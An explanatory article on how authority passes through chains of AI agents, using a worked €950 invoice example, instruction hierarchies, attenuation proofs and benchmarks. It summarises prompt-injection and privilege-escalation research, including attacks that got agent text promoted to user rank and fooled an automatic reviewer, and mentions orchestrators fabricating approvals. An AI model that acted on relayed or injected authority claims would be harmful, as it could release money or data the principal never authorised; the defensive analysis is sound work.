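# Relayed authority claims and trust ceilings in chains of AI agents

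## Chains of AI agents and the people who authorize them

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly plans a step, acts through software tools and reads the outcome. When one agent hands part of a task to another, the two form a chain. The agent that divides the task and instructs others is the orchestrator, and an agent that receives its task from another agent is a subagent. Chains can have more than two levels. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, subagents can start their own subagents, by default up to three layers below the main conversation.

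Every chain of agents has principals, the people and organizations whose instructions the agents should follow. The operator is the business or developer that deploys and configures the system (OpenAI's documents say "developer"), and the user is the person who then gives it a task. Security researchers often use "principal" for software as well. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) count five layers of principal, from the human user and the operator down through the orchestrator and its subagents to the tools. They still hold that legitimate authority comes from the human and that every later action should trace back to something a person delegated.

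That tracing gets hard in a chain, because the person talks to the first agent and a different agent acts. The acting agent may learn what the person allowed only from a line in another agent's message, such as "the user authorized this". This is a relayed claim, an agent's report that someone else said or approved something.

### Why developers split work among agents

The usual reason for using subagents is the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Instructions, conversation, file contents and tool output all take up space in it. According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, useful information in a long session gets buried under test logs and exploration notes, and the model's performance degrades as less relevant detail accumulates. A subagent does the work that produces this clutter in its own window and returns a summary. Several subagents can also run in parallel, splitting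 the analysis of a document too long for any one model into smaller jobs.

Anthropic's reasons also include using cheaper models for simple jobs and controlling which tools each agent can use. Tool control is more relevant to questions of authority. An operator can give a reviewing agent read-only access, or keep a payment credential away from the agent that reads incoming mail.

Splitting a task among subagents costs more because each does its own model and tool work, which uses more tokens (the units of text that developers pay for). OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* advises developers to start with one agent and add specialists only when they materially improve matters such as the isolation of capabilities or policies. It warns that splitting too early produces more prompts and "more approval surfaces" without necessarily making the work better.

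Most organizations made little use of agent chains by mid-2026. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government that drew on conversations with insurers, financial firms, online marketplaces and startups, found that deliberate coordination between agents was rare outside programming, where orchestrators already started workers for parallel sub-tasks. Some customer-service systems had a router agent that passed each query to a specialist. The report covered only a selection of firms in a fast-moving market, and delegation is now starting to appear in general products. At the setting OpenAI calls Ultra, a user may set off a chain without asking for one, because ChatGPT can start subagents on its own.

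### What a subagent receives

A subagent in Claude Code starts with a fresh context window. It receives a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from whoever defined the subagent, and a task prompt from the orchestrator. It does not receive the user's conversation or the files that the orchestrator has already read. In its guide for developers who build their own agents, Anthropic describes the task prompt as the only channel from parent to subagent.

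Most Claude Code subagents load the project's written instruction files and any centrally managed policy files separately from the orchestrator's prompt. A company's standing rules can therefore reach the subagent in the company's own words, while the user's recent messages arrive as the orchestrator's summary.

Claude Code's ordinary subagents also cannot question the user directly, because Claude Code removes the tool for doing so. When a subagent attempts an action that needs permission, however, the surrounding software still shows the user a prompt that names the subagent. Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, has a similar arrangement. OpenAI's *Subagents* states that if nobody is available to answer, the action fails and the error goes back to the parent workflow.

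Other designs pass on much more. Claude Code's fork, a kind of subagent, inherits the entire conversation. In OpenAI's toolkit, an agent can either act as a manager, calling specialists as tools and keeping control of the reply, or make a handoff, in which a specialist takes over the conversation. OpenAI's *Handoffs* says that the agent taking over receives the whole history by default, though a developer can filter it. Reid and colleagues saw the same practice in the tightly scoped customer-service systems they looked at. Unlike an agent with only a task message, an agent with the full history can look up what the user wrote, as long as nothing has filtered or altered the record on the way.

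Surapani and colleagues trace the loss one step further, to the tool call. The orchestrator summarizes the user's task and the subagent gets a partial description. The subagent then calls a service with a credential that identifies the software it runs in, not the user. The service receives a valid request, but the action is, in their words, "authenticated but semantically detached from the original authorization".

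### An expense assistant and a €950 invoice

Suppose a company runs an expense assistant that may pay registered suppliers up to €5,000 per invoice. Dana, an employee who uses it, may approve invoices up to €2,000. She tells the orchestrator to pay this month's invoices of up to €800 each. The orchestrator cannot move money because it lacks the payment credential. A payment subagent holds that credential, and the company has configured it to pay up to €1,000 per invoice. Later the orchestrator tells the subagent that Dana has approved €950 for one supplier.

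| Where the figure comes from | Amount per invoice | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Company policy for the expense assistant | €5,000 | Payments to registered suppliers |
| Dana's approval limit | €2,000 | Invoices she may approve |
| The company's configuration of the payment subagent | €1,000 | Payments this subagent may make |
| Dana's request to the orchestrator | €800 | This month's invoices |
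| The orchestrator's later message | €950 | One supplier, with Dana's reported approval |

The company's division of labor is common but not universal. Claude Code, for example, lets a developer connect a tool server to one subagent and keep it out of the main conversation. By contrast, subagents in ChatGPT's hosted work environment use the tools of the chat that started them, and Codex subagents inherit the parent's sandbox policy (the rules that limit what an agent's software can access) unless a developer sets a different one for a particular agent.

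The payment subagent would receive the same €950 message in several different situations. Dana may have written a second note after she saw the invoice. The orchestrator may have misread a remark of hers, lost track of the original limit over a long session, or made up the approval; Reid and colleagues list fabricating answers and losing track of a conversation among the known failings of language models. Or the supplier may have written the words in an invoice that the orchestrator read and trusted.

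### Ability, permission and two kinds of trust

The question of whether the payment subagent "trusts" the orchestrator combines four separate issues, and a chain can get one of them right and another badly wrong.

The payment subagent has the tools and credentials to make payments and the orchestrator doesn't, but this doesn't settle what either is authorized to do. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes between what an agent's tools let it invoke and what it may do with them. In the paper's example, a user permits an agent to send one summary to one person, Alice. The system records the restriction properly but then issues a credential that carries only a general permission to send mail. If the agent addresses the summary to Bob and the mail service has only the credential to check, the service will correctly validate the credential and deliver the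 summary.

Permission covers particular actions under particular conditions. Access to a document, for instance, need not include the right to send it to anyone. In Zhou and Zhang's terms, a grant delegates part of the user's authority to an agent, on stated conditions and within the organization's policy. An approval is an explicit confirmation, from the user or a designated reviewer, that permits a sensitive operation or widens the grant. Dana's request is a grant covering this month's invoices, up to €800 each. The €950 invoice would need an approval that widens the grant for one supplier, and the orchestrator reports that such an approval exists.

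Instruction trust is the weight an agent gives to instructions from a given source. The payment subagent has good reason to give the orchestrator's instructions a lot of weight on routine matters, such as which invoice to pay first or when to stop. A subagent that questioned every such message would be useless. But the right to direct work does not include the right to grant permissions. Claude Code makes roughly this distinction. A subagent treats messages from the agent that launched it, including mid-task corrections, as normal direction and acts on them within its own permission settings. However, an agent's message does not count as the user's approval for a pending permission prompt.

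That leaves trust in information, which is about whether to believe something. In another version of the Alice example, the user has permitted delivery to a partner's contact, and a trusted directory identifies Alice as that contact. The agent can rely on the directory because the user's permission already covers whoever the contact is. The agent then retrieves a document containing an instruction to copy Bob as well. Even if everything the document reports is accurate, it has no authority to add a recipient. Zhou and Zhang give the further example of a source that may answer only "yes" or "no" when asked whether a draft is approved for release. This format leaves little room for smuggled instructions, but a "yes" could still lead the agent to send confidential data outside the organization, so the source needs the authority to give that answer.

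A relayed approval is awkward because it falls into more than one of these categories. "Dana approved €950" is information about a permission, but it comes from an orchestrator whose directions the subagent normally follows, and the subagent is already able to act on it. The subagent might reasonably judge the statement more likely true than not, since orchestrators mostly pass on what users tell them. It still needs to determine whether "probably true" is enough to release money, however confident it is in the orchestrator's general competence.

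Surapani and colleagues make a related separation with two diagrams of the same system. One traces who holds authority and who passed it to whom, and the other traces where each piece of text came from and where it can flow. They want the system to consult both whenever an agent calls a tool, the first to establish what authority is available and the second to establish whether the text behind the proposed action may draw on it. In the invoice case, the last step of the content's route is clear, since the message came from the orchestrator, but it is unclear whether any authority from Dana came with it.

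### Two questions about the payment subagent

Much of the security literature leans toward the view that a subagent should not have more latitude, meaning a wider range of actions it may take without asking again, than the agent that instructs it. *Bounded Agents* (2026) treats every step from user to orchestrator to subagent to tool as a place where the scope of authority should narrow, and Reid and colleagues write that when an agent creates other agents, their authority should generally be a subset of the parent's. Here, the orchestrator is working under a grant of €800 per invoice and cannot make payments itself, while the payment subagent has a configured limit of €1,000 and the credential to use it. But the company set the subagent's limit directly, not through the orchestrator. That limit could be a permission in its own right, or an outer bound on whatever the subagent's instructors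 properly ask for. The choice between these readings depends on how the operator's instructions rank against the user's and on how the several limits combine.

The subagent has to decide how to treat the claim "the user authorized this." *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the agent sending a request may not be the source of its authority, so the receiver has to verify both the request and the authority behind it. The payment subagent may well be able to confirm that the message came from the orchestrator, but it cannot see whether Dana approved the invoice. If she did and the subagent refuses, a legitimate supplier waits for money and Dana has to repeat herself. If she did not and the subagent pays, the company has paid out €950 based only on the orchestrator's message.

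The case is harder than it first looks because a €950 payment falls within the company's policy, Dana's approval limit and the subagent's own configuration. It exceeds only the €800 limit in Dana's request, and the subagent would know of that limit only if the orchestrator included it in the task message. The later message lifting the limit comes through the same channel.

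## How the ranking of operators above users carries over to subagents

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public description of how the company's models should behave. It centers on a six-level ranking of instructions by source. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one from the higher-ranked source. The lowest level carries no authority.

| Level | Where the instruction comes from | What can override it |
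|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, only through the Model Spec and its detailed policies | Nothing in a conversation |
| System | OpenAI, through the Model Spec or a system message | Root |
| Developer | The operator | Root and system |
| User | The person using the product | Root, system and developer |
| Guideline | Defaults in the Model Spec, such as tone | Any instruction from an operator or user, even an implied one |
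| No authority | Assistant messages, tool outputs, quoted text, files and images | Not an instruction, unless a higher level lends it authority |

OpenAI put the root authority level above the system level in its Model Spec in September 2025 and published the wording quoted below on October 27. It has issued two versions since, on December 18, 2025 and August 18, 2026. The changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* mostly concern teenage users, false premises and candor about what a model can do. None concern authority levels or delegation, although both entries also refer to small edits that OpenAI does not describe. All versions describe intended behavior. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI calls the document a target and acknowledges that its models do not fully meet it.

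### Why the operator outranks the user

OpenAI treats operator and user messages the same way unless they conflict, in which case the model should follow the operator. In one of its examples, an operator sets up a math tutor that gives ninth-graders hints instead of answers. A student tells the tutor to ignore its instructions and solve the problem. The model should keep giving hints.

OpenAI argues for giving operators this much latitude because those who restrict users too heavily will lose them to competitors. That argument works for consumer apps but applies poorly to Dana, who can't take her employer's invoices to a rival assistant. A simpler justification in her case is that the money belongs to the company, and she can approve invoices only because the company lets her.

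Users cannot override an operator, but an operator can let them decide some matters. A user's instruction on such a matter then doesn't conflict with any higher-level instruction. For example, the company lets Dana approve invoices up to €2,000. But an operator can delegate only authority it has. In another of OpenAI's examples, an operator tells a library assistant that it may output any book in full on request, and a user asks for one. The model should refuse because the rule on respecting creators' rights is at root level, so the operator cannot waive it.

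By the same reasoning, a subagent can reject some relayed claims without investigating them. Suppose the orchestrator tells the payment subagent that Dana has approved a €6,000 invoice. That is above both her own €2,000 limit and the company's €5,000 limit. Her approval would have no effect even if it were real, so the subagent doesn't need to check whether the orchestrator reported it accurately.

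The company outranks Dana, but its €1,000 limit for the payment subagent doesn't override her €800 limit. The two limits don't conflict, since a payment of €700 is within both. A model that follows all applicable instructions, as OpenAI wants, stays within €800. The result could change if the company meant the €1,000 as a grant of authority made directly to the subagent.

When two messages at the same level conflict, the subagent follows the later one. If Dana herself writes that €950 is fine for one supplier, her new message replaces the €800 limit for that supplier. The orchestrator's report of her approval would have the same effect if the subagent counted it as a user message.

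### Text that has no authority by default

A model should treat any instructions inside tool outputs, attachments or quoted text as information to consider, rather than commands to follow. In OpenAI's example, a spam filter receives a comment that advertises a cryptocurrency and includes a note, addressed to language models, that the comment is not spam. The filter should consider the note as part of the comment and answer that the comment is spam.

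This is because almost anyone could have written such text. A web page, an email or a supplier's invoice can contain sentences that look exactly like an operator's instructions, and OpenAI warns that it may be extremely hard for a model to tell them from real ones when nothing marks the boundary between the two.

Assistant messages, the model's own earlier output, have no authority either, though the reason is less obvious. OpenAI does not give one explicitly, but there are good ones. Operators can insert "assistant" messages that no model wrote. And if a model's output had authority, the model could give authority to any instruction it had read by repeating it. OpenAI also tells models not to let lower-level content, including their own previous messages, influence how they interpret higher-level rules.

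A higher-level instruction can delegate some of its authority to text that has none. In OpenAI's example, the operator of a shop's customer-service assistant quotes a customer's communication preferences and tells the model to adapt its style to them but ignore anything that would affect substance. The preferences include a thank-you at the end of every reply and whatever shipping discount the customer requests. The model should add the thank-you but refuse requests for free shipping, because the operator gave the quoted text authority only over style.

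Users can also delegate authority implicitly. Someone who asks a coding assistant to build a feature presumably wants it to follow the project's AGENTS file, which contains instructions for agents working on the code. OpenAI expects the model to consider where such a file came from. A file in the project's directory deserves more trust than one in a downloads folder, and a random web page deserves none. If the user might have wanted the model to follow an instruction, but doing so could have serious side effects, the model should ask.

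An orchestrator fits this pattern fairly well. Its output has no authority by default because it is a model, but Dana's request gives it some. It can sort the invoices, decide which to pay first and tell the subagent to start, but nobody has given it the authority to raise Dana's limit.

### When a label overstates the author's authority

A model receives a conversation as a series of messages, each labelled system, developer, user, assistant or tool. The application sets these labels, and OpenAI gives each instruction the authority level of the message that contains it. This works well when one person talks to one model. In a chain, the software often takes the orchestrator's output, which had no authority in its original conversation, and makes it the first user message in the subagent's conversation. If the orchestrator also writes the subagent's standing instructions, those may arrive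 as a developer message.

This can happen without anyone deciding to promote the text, because tasks go in the user slot. OpenAI defines the slot as covering input from end users, but also calls it "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model".

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Gets Root*, examined the consequences in six coding-agent programs. They compared the rank text has when it first enters an agent with the rank the surrounding software gives it when preparing input for a later model call. In all six programs, text could gain rank between the two. They also saw one model refuse a harmful request in tool output, then carry out the same request when it arrived in the user slot.

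Three of the programs had an automatic reviewer, a separate model call that decides whether to allow a risky action, partly by looking for evidence that the user wanted it. In one test, the reviewer correctly rated an action as high-risk but allowed it after mistaking text written by an agent for the user's explicit approval. He and colleagues achieved all 13 attack objectives on all six programs when nothing restricted the agents' actions, and again on the three programs with a reviewer switched on. Scheduled tasks and long-running goals produced the same gain in rank, so the problem isn't confined to chains of agents.

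These were deliberate attacks, so they don't show how often text gains rank in ordinary use. But if an honest orchestrator misreports what Dana said, its mistake gains rank in the same way. Training the subagent to respect the ranking more strictly would not help, because the models in these tests were already following the labels they could see. OpenAI notes that its Model Spec describes the model, not the entire product, and the software that fills the slots is part of the rest of the product.

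### The lowest of three levels

The safe rule for a chain is to give each message the lowest of the level of its slot, the level of its author, and the authority delegated to that author. A person's or organization's level is their own rank. An agent has no rank of its own, so the rule uses the level of the principal it works for, and the delegation determines how much of that principal's authority the agent may use.

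| Message to the payment subagent | Slot | Author's level | What the author may decide | Authority of the message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's limit of €1,000 per invoice | Developer | Developer | Company policy | Developer |
| The orchestrator's instruction to pay the oldest invoice first | User | User, on Dana's behalf | How to carry out her request | User, for the order of work |
| The orchestrator's report that Dana approved €950 | User | User, on Dana's behalf | Not her limits | None on the limit; information only |
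| Standing instructions that the orchestrator wrote | Developer | User, on Dana's behalf | How to carry out her request | User, within her request |
| A supplier's text that the orchestrator copied into the task | User | None | Nothing | None |

Each part of the rule is needed. If it left out the author's level, an orchestrator could gain an operator's rank by writing in the developer slot. If it left out the delegation, the orchestrator could use all of Dana's authority, up to €2,000, on any invoice. It includes the slot because senders sometimes lower the rank of text on purpose, for example when an operator puts a sample instruction in quotation marks for the model to analyze.

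OpenAI does not state this rule, and its Spec, read literally, ranks a message only by the slot it arrives in. But the Spec makes an exception that is consistent with the rule. When a user or operator pastes in untrusted text without marking it, the model should try to work out where that text starts and ends and treat it as if it were in quotation marks. When the origin of an instruction is unclear, the model should lean toward asking before it does anything with serious consequences. The lowest-level rule applies the same caution to whole messages written by other agents.

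A subagent can apply the rule only if it can identify who wrote each piece of text, and often it cannot. OpenAI says that a model in an application built on its programming interface cannot determine whether there is an end user separate from the developer. The software that passes the text along has this information, so it has to record the author. Anthropic's interface, as He and colleagues describe it, offers a small precedent, since it places tool results inside user messages but in marked blocks that keep them distinct from what the user typed. A chain would need similar marks for text from orchestrators, and the model would then have more ranks to keep in order.

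### How well models handle many levels

*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can do that. Its scheme keeps the usual slots and tags each instruction with a visible rank within its slot. A designer could use these tags to rank an orchestrator's text below Dana's own words even when both arrive as user messages.

The benchmark has 853 tasks. In 427 of them, the model solves a programming problem while following 12 style instructions, each with a different rank. If the instruction ranked fourth asks for double quotation marks and the one ranked sixth asks for single ones, the model should follow the fourth. The other 426 tasks add conflicting instructions, with up to seven ranks, to prompts from 46 real agents. A model passes a task only if it follows every instruction that doesn't conflict with a higher-ranked one, and its code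 must also work.

The best of 13 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7% of the tasks, and GPT-5.4 passed 39.4%. OpenAI reported over 99% for the earlier GPT-5 on tests with only two levels, such as keeping a system prompt secret. Part of the gap comes from the all-or-nothing scoring. On the programming tasks, GPT-5.4 followed all six winning style instructions 67.9% of the time. If its errors were independent, it would have followed each instruction about 94% of the time. Some of the grading was also faulty. A human reviewer checked 100 of the model-written tests for the agent tasks and found 81 faithful, 11 unclear and 8 wrong.

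Still, 94% is a poor rate if one of the instructions is a payment limit, and newer models did no better. GPT-5.4 passed 60.9% of the programming tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol 52.5% and Claude Opus 5 50.4%. (The latter two ran with different sampling settings, so small differences mean little.)

Zhang and colleagues also found that accuracy fell by 6.8 to 24.1 percentage points, depending on the model, when they increased the number of ranks from six to 12. They attribute the drop to the extra ranks, but the comparison doesn't quite isolate that effect. The 12-rank version averaged almost ten conflicts per task, while the six-rank version had none, so a model could pass the six-rank version without using the ranks.

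When the researchers replaced rank tags (lowest number wins) with score tags (highest number wins), GPT-5.4 lost 8.4 points on the programming tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 8.0, although the same instructions still took priority. GPT-5.4 passed 15.5% of the programming tasks with reasoning turned off and 60.9% with it set to high. This is a problem for chains, because developers often give simple jobs to cheaper subagents, which may use less reasoning.

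The conflicts in the benchmark involved no attempt to deceive the model, each appeared within a single message, and the tags were always correct. A payment chain guarantees none of these conditions, though it probably has four or five sources of instruction rather than 12. A designer who takes the results seriously would show the subagent few levels of authority and have ordinary payment software enforce the €1,000 limit, since that software doesn't have to interpret anything.

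### What "the same scope" means for a subagent

Under OpenAI's rules on autonomy, a model may create subagents only if its instructions explicitly authorize it. OpenAI lists this as a high-risk activity, alongside hacking and self-modification. Before acting on a long task, a model should also agree with the user on a scope that defines which sub-goals it may pursue, what costs and other side effects are acceptable, and when it must stop and ask. OpenAI suggests storing the scope as a structured record, with fields such as permitted tools, maximum cost and latest time.

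A model that delegates must ensure that its subagents, and their subagents, work under "the same scope" and respect later changes, including orders to stop. Only "the original user or developer" may approve a change to the scope. OpenAI allows no exception for an action that seems to be in the user's interest.

The word "original" prevents the orchestrator from approving a wider scope for its own subagent, which it could otherwise do as the "user" in the subagent's conversation. The "or" doesn't let a user override the operator, because the whole clause is subject to the ranking. Dana can widen her own request from €800 to as much as €2,000, but she can't widen the company's policy.

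Giving subagents literally the same scope as the assistant that delegates to them can cause problems. OpenAI gives the example of an assistant that books a business trip to London with a total budget of $4,000. If it delegates the flights, hotel and local transport to three subagents and gives each a copy of its scope, they could spend $12,000 between them. A shared budget would prevent this, but the hotel agent would still have permission to buy flights. For permissions, a better rule is that a subagent's scope be no wider than the assistant's. OpenAI says that a good scope keeps breadth and access to a minimum, and compares this to least privilege, the security principle of giving each component only the access it needs.

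A restriction, such as a deadline, a duty to ask first or an order to stop, has to reach every subagent intact. An orchestrator that summarizes can easily drop one. If it shortens Dana's instruction to "Pay this month's invoices", the €800 limit is lost and the subagent gets a wider permission than Dana gave. Each handoff can therefore cut permissions but must keep every restriction. Other researchers have written formal proofs of this property.

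OpenAI makes the agent that delegates responsible for passing on the scope. The subagent must also stay within the agreed scope, but if the delegating agent leaves out a limit, the subagent can exceed it despite trying to comply.

### A cap set by the instructor or by the original principal

The rule that a subagent should not exceed the authority behind its instructions can take two forms. An instructor cap limits the subagent to what its immediate instructor is allowed to authorize. An original-principal cap limits it to what the person or organization that started the task has authorized and was entitled to authorize. Either cap has to be based on permission rather than ability. The orchestrator has no payment credential, so a cap based on its own abilities would stop the payment subagent from paying anything.

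At the start of the invoice task, both caps are €800, because Dana authorized payments up to that amount and the orchestrator may pass on instructions for payments up to that amount. They differ if Dana approves the €950 invoice through a permission prompt that goes directly from the subagent to her. The orchestrator never received that approval, so an instructor cap would still limit payments to €800. An original-principal cap would allow the €950 payment, as would OpenAI's clause, since the original user has approved the change.

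An instructor cap can also be too loose. Suppose the company lets the orchestrator authorize payments up to €5,000 because it serves senior managers as well as Dana, and has raised the payment subagent's limit to match. If Dana asks for a €3,000 invoice to be paid, an instructor cap would allow it because the orchestrator can authorize that amount for some people. An original-principal cap would block it because Dana's limit is €2,000. Wrongly allowing a payment is more serious than delaying one to a supplier, as in the first case, because money leaves the company at the request of someone who had no right to release it.

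The original-principal cap is not enough on its own. Suppose the orchestrator tells the subagent to pay only invoices under €500 for now, because it is still checking the larger ones for duplicates. Dana's delegation covers this instruction, but a subagent that looked only at Dana's request could ignore it and pay invoices of up to €800. An instructor should be able to lower the limit for its subagent, while only a principal with the right to do so can raise it.

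With the original figures and no such temporary restriction, the payment subagent can pay an invoice of up to €800 without new approval. Its own configuration blocks payments above €1,000, whatever Dana may have said. Whether the orchestrator's report of her approval is true matters only for invoices between those two amounts, such as the €950 one.

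## Setting a ceiling that can only fall along the chain

If instructors can lower a subagent's limit but not raise it, the ceiling cannot rise anywhere between Dana and the last agent in the chain. Security researchers call this monotone attenuation. Attenuation means passing on a grant no wider than the one received, and "monotone" means that this holds at every step, so a later agent cannot regain authority that an earlier one did not pass on. An orchestrator may pass on its whole scope, which leaves the ceiling unchanged.

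Several recent proposals include narrowing at each handoff, but Surapani and colleagues describe it as a design intuition shared by a few early sources, not a settled consensus. The formal argument for narrowing is short, and most of the difficulty is in its assumptions.

### How two scopes combine

In *Bounded Agents*, a scope has four parts: the resources an agent may use (R), the types of action it may take (A), the classes of data it may handle (D) and the combinations of actions it may not perform (X). To combine two scopes, the system keeps only the resources, actions and data classes that appear in both, and merges the two lists of forbidden combinations:

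S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The symbol ⊓, called the meet, stands for this overlap. Permissions can only shrink and prohibitions can only accumulate. Each agent's scope is the overlap of its instructor's scope and the scope of its own role:

S(pᵢ) = S(pᵢ₋₁) ⊓ S_role(pᵢ)

Here p₀ is the person who starts the task, p₁ is the orchestrator and p₂ is its subagent. The role scope is whatever the organization lets that kind of agent do for anyone. The limits can be combined in any order, so an auditor can collect all those that apply to a subagent and work out its scope without replaying the chain.

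A session also has six budget limits, which cover the number of handoffs, the total "blast radius" (a score for potential damage), irreversible effects, the sensitivity of the data, combinations of actions across domains, and computing cost. The system sets these limits at the start, and they can only fall along the chain. Whatever a parent agent has used counts against its child's limits.

The blast radius depends on a score between 0 and 1 for each resource, which reflects how many people or systems it affects, how hard the damage is to reverse and how sensitive the data is. In the paper's illustration, a calendar entry scores 0.14, a shared team document 0.40 and an external email 0.78. By default, each handoff cuts the ceiling to 70% of its previous value. If a session starts at 1, the orchestrator's ceiling is 0.7, which is too low to send an external email, and its subagent's is 0.49.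 The handoff alone rules out the email, even though nobody has decided that it is dangerous. The paper's proof requires only that the ceiling never rise, so a designer can drop the automatic cut and keep the guarantee.

Software outside the models calculates the ceiling and treats messages between agents as data, never as authorization. The orchestrator's report that Dana approved €950 therefore does not change the ceiling. If authority is missing, ambiguous or impossible to verify, the system refuses the action.

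*Bounded Agents* leaves the details of individual calls, such as the sum in a payment, to other controls, so none of the four parts or six limits is an amount per invoice. A payment chain needs that amount as an extra component, and the natural way to combine two amounts is to take the lower one.

### Capabilities in 1966

The idea is much older than language models. According to the computing history *Early Capability Architectures*, Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT introduced the term "capability" in 1966, in a design for an operating system that ran several users' programs at once. A capability identifies an object, such as a section of memory, and specifies what its holder may do with it. Each program ran with a list of capabilities and could use only the objects on that list.

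A program could create a subordinate, which started with an empty list of capabilities. The creator could then copy capabilities to it, but only from the creator's own list, and could choose which rights to include. A programmer debugging faulty code, for example, could run it in a subordinate that had no access to files the code might destroy.

Forgotten permissions are easier to notice when a subagent starts from an empty list than when it inherits all of the orchestrator's permissions, as in some agent products. If the orchestrator forgets to pass on a permission the subagent needs, the task fails and somebody notices. With inheritance, the task still succeeds when the orchestrator forgets to remove a permission, so the excess goes unnoticed.

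The 1966 rule, applied literally to the invoice chain, would have the same flaw as a cap based on ability, because the orchestrator has no payment credential to copy. The formula from *Bounded Agents* avoids this flaw only if the orchestrator's role scope lets it pass on authority for payments. Dennis and Van Horn also let a program call a procedure that ran with the capabilities of the procedure's creator instead of the caller's, an early mechanism similar to the separate grants that allow exceptions to a falling ceiling.

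### The invoice chain in four dimensions

Suppose the sources that limit each payment's amount also limit when the permission expires, which suppliers it covers and whether the payment subagent may delegate further. The company has six registered suppliers, A to F.

| Source of the limit | Amount per invoice | Expires | Suppliers | Further delegations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy | €5,000 | Friday 18:00 | A, B, C, D, E, F | 1 |
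| Dana's approval limit | €2,000 | 31 December | A, B, C, D | No limit |
| Dana's request | €800 | Friday 12:00 | A, B, C | No limit |
| Configuration of the payment subagent | €1,000 | Thursday 15:00 | B, C, D, E | 0 |
| **Resulting ceiling** | **€800** | **Thursday 15:00** | **B, C** | **0** |

The lowest amount is still Dana's €800, but the earliest expiry time comes from the subagent's configuration. No single source sets the whole ceiling, so it would be wrong to copy every limit from the "strictest" one.

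Each combined amount is the lowest that any source sets, but the combined supplier list can be shorter than every source's list because it includes only the suppliers they all allow. Here only B and C remain, although each source allows at least three suppliers. If the subagent's configuration covered only E and F, no supplier would be on every list and the subagent could pay nobody, even though every source permits some payments.

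The number of further delegations allowed falls by one with each handoff, even when nobody tightens the limit. The company allows two handoffs after Dana's request, and the orchestrator has used one by starting the payment subagent.

"No limit" has to be an explicit entry, because if a blank meant "no limit", an orchestrator could remove a restriction by leaving it out. Treating a blank as "nothing allowed" is safer, but a subagent would then stop whenever Dana failed to mention an expiry time, so somebody has to fill in sensible defaults before the task starts.

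### Why delegation cannot amplify authority

Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, prove that a chain of such steps can never widen the original grant. Their grants list effects, such as paying supplier B up to €800, rather than access to a payment tool. A grant can also carry obligations, such as a manager's approval before release, and conditions on when it is valid. It can limit which sources may settle open details, such as which directory may identify a recipient.

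A grant γ′ is at or below another grant γ, written γ′ ≤ γ, if it allows no effect that γ doesn't allow, keeps all of γ's obligations and constraints, and is valid only when γ is valid. An agent delegates by issuing a grant at or below its own. By the theorem, if every handoff is such a delegation and a checkpoint verifies the grant behind each call, then every grant in the chain is at or below the original, so no route through the chain permits an effect that the original doesn't allow.

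The proof is by induction on the number of handoffs. With no handoffs, the only grant is the original, γ₀, which is at or below itself. For the inductive step, we assume that the grant after k handoffs, γₖ, is at or below γ₀. The next grant, γₖ₊₁, is at or below γₖ by the definition of delegation. A subset of a subset is a subset, and the obligations, constraints and conditions carry over in the same way, so γₖ₊₁ is also at or below γ₀. Every grant in a chain of any length is therefore at or below γ₀. A checkpoint compares every call with one of these grants, so it cannot permit an effect that γ₀ does not allow.

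The argument doesn't depend on how the models behave. It holds even if an attacker controls the orchestrator, as long as the attacker doesn't control the checkpoints. The mathematics is simple, though. By definition, a single delegation cannot widen a grant, and the theorem extends this to repeated delegation. It is harder to build a system that meets the theorem's assumptions.

| Assumption | What it requires | How the invoice chain could violate it |
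|---|---|---|
| Every handoff attenuates | Something compares each new grant with the previous one | The orchestrator's grant allows €800 and the subagent's allows €1,000 |
| Grants are authentic | Signed grants arrive through a channel that ordinary text cannot enter | The words "Dana approved €950" change the limit |
| Terms are explicit | The credential carries the actual limits, and the checkpoint can evaluate them | The credential says only "may pay" |
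| Checking is complete | Every effect passes a checkpoint, which refuses calls whose effects it does not know | The subagent finds a second payment key in a file |
| Reservations are atomic | Checking a shared limit and reserving part of it happen in one step | Two subagents spend the same remaining €700 |

The first assumption failed in a test reported in *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*. The researchers impersonated senders, altered requests and replayed old ones, 100 times each, and the system rejected every attempt. They then added a right to approve reimbursements to the scope that a patient had passed to a hospital. The component that verifies the delegation path accepted the change because it does not compare successive scopes. This was a single test of one component, but the design means that repeating it would give the same result. A complete and authentic record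 of a chain can therefore show authority growing. *SentinelAgent* (2026) describes a system that does compare scopes. Its central service signs a new delegation only if the new scope is a subset of the previous one.

The assumption of complete checking is hard to satisfy on an ordinary computer. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, proves a similar result for skills, the third-party extensions that give agents new abilities. That result requires a "capability-safe" environment, where a program can gain authority only through what others explicitly give it. On the agent platform OpenClaw, skills run with the agent's full system privileges, so they can bypass a scope that is written down but not enforced.

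The effects a checkpoint permits can also differ from the effects that occur. To prevent this, Wei and Xiong require each service to publish an accurate description of everything a call can do. If the payment service also sends supplier data to an outside processor and its description omits this, the checkpoint allows that disclosure when it approves a payment. They acknowledge that this assumption is the hard one to satisfy for third-party services whose workings are hidden.

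Evidence from real deployments is lacking. Wei and Xiong specify their model but don't measure it in operation. The implementation in *Bounded Agents* gave the expected answer in all 99 test scenarios, which had chains of two to eight handoffs and included 76 that called for a refusal. That is good evidence that the software follows its rules, but it can't show whether an organization would write the right rules.

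### Scopes that nobody can compare

To check that one scope is no wider than another, a system needs an agreed ordering. Amounts in euros have one. But if the orchestrator's scope covers "office suppliers" and the subagent's role covers "suppliers in the euro area", neither contains the other, and the system can find the overlap only if it has a list of the suppliers in both groups. Even comparing €800 with $900 requires an exchange rate and a date. Wei and Xiong argue that the cryptography for attenuation already exists and that agents lack a shared vocabulary for what they are attenuating.

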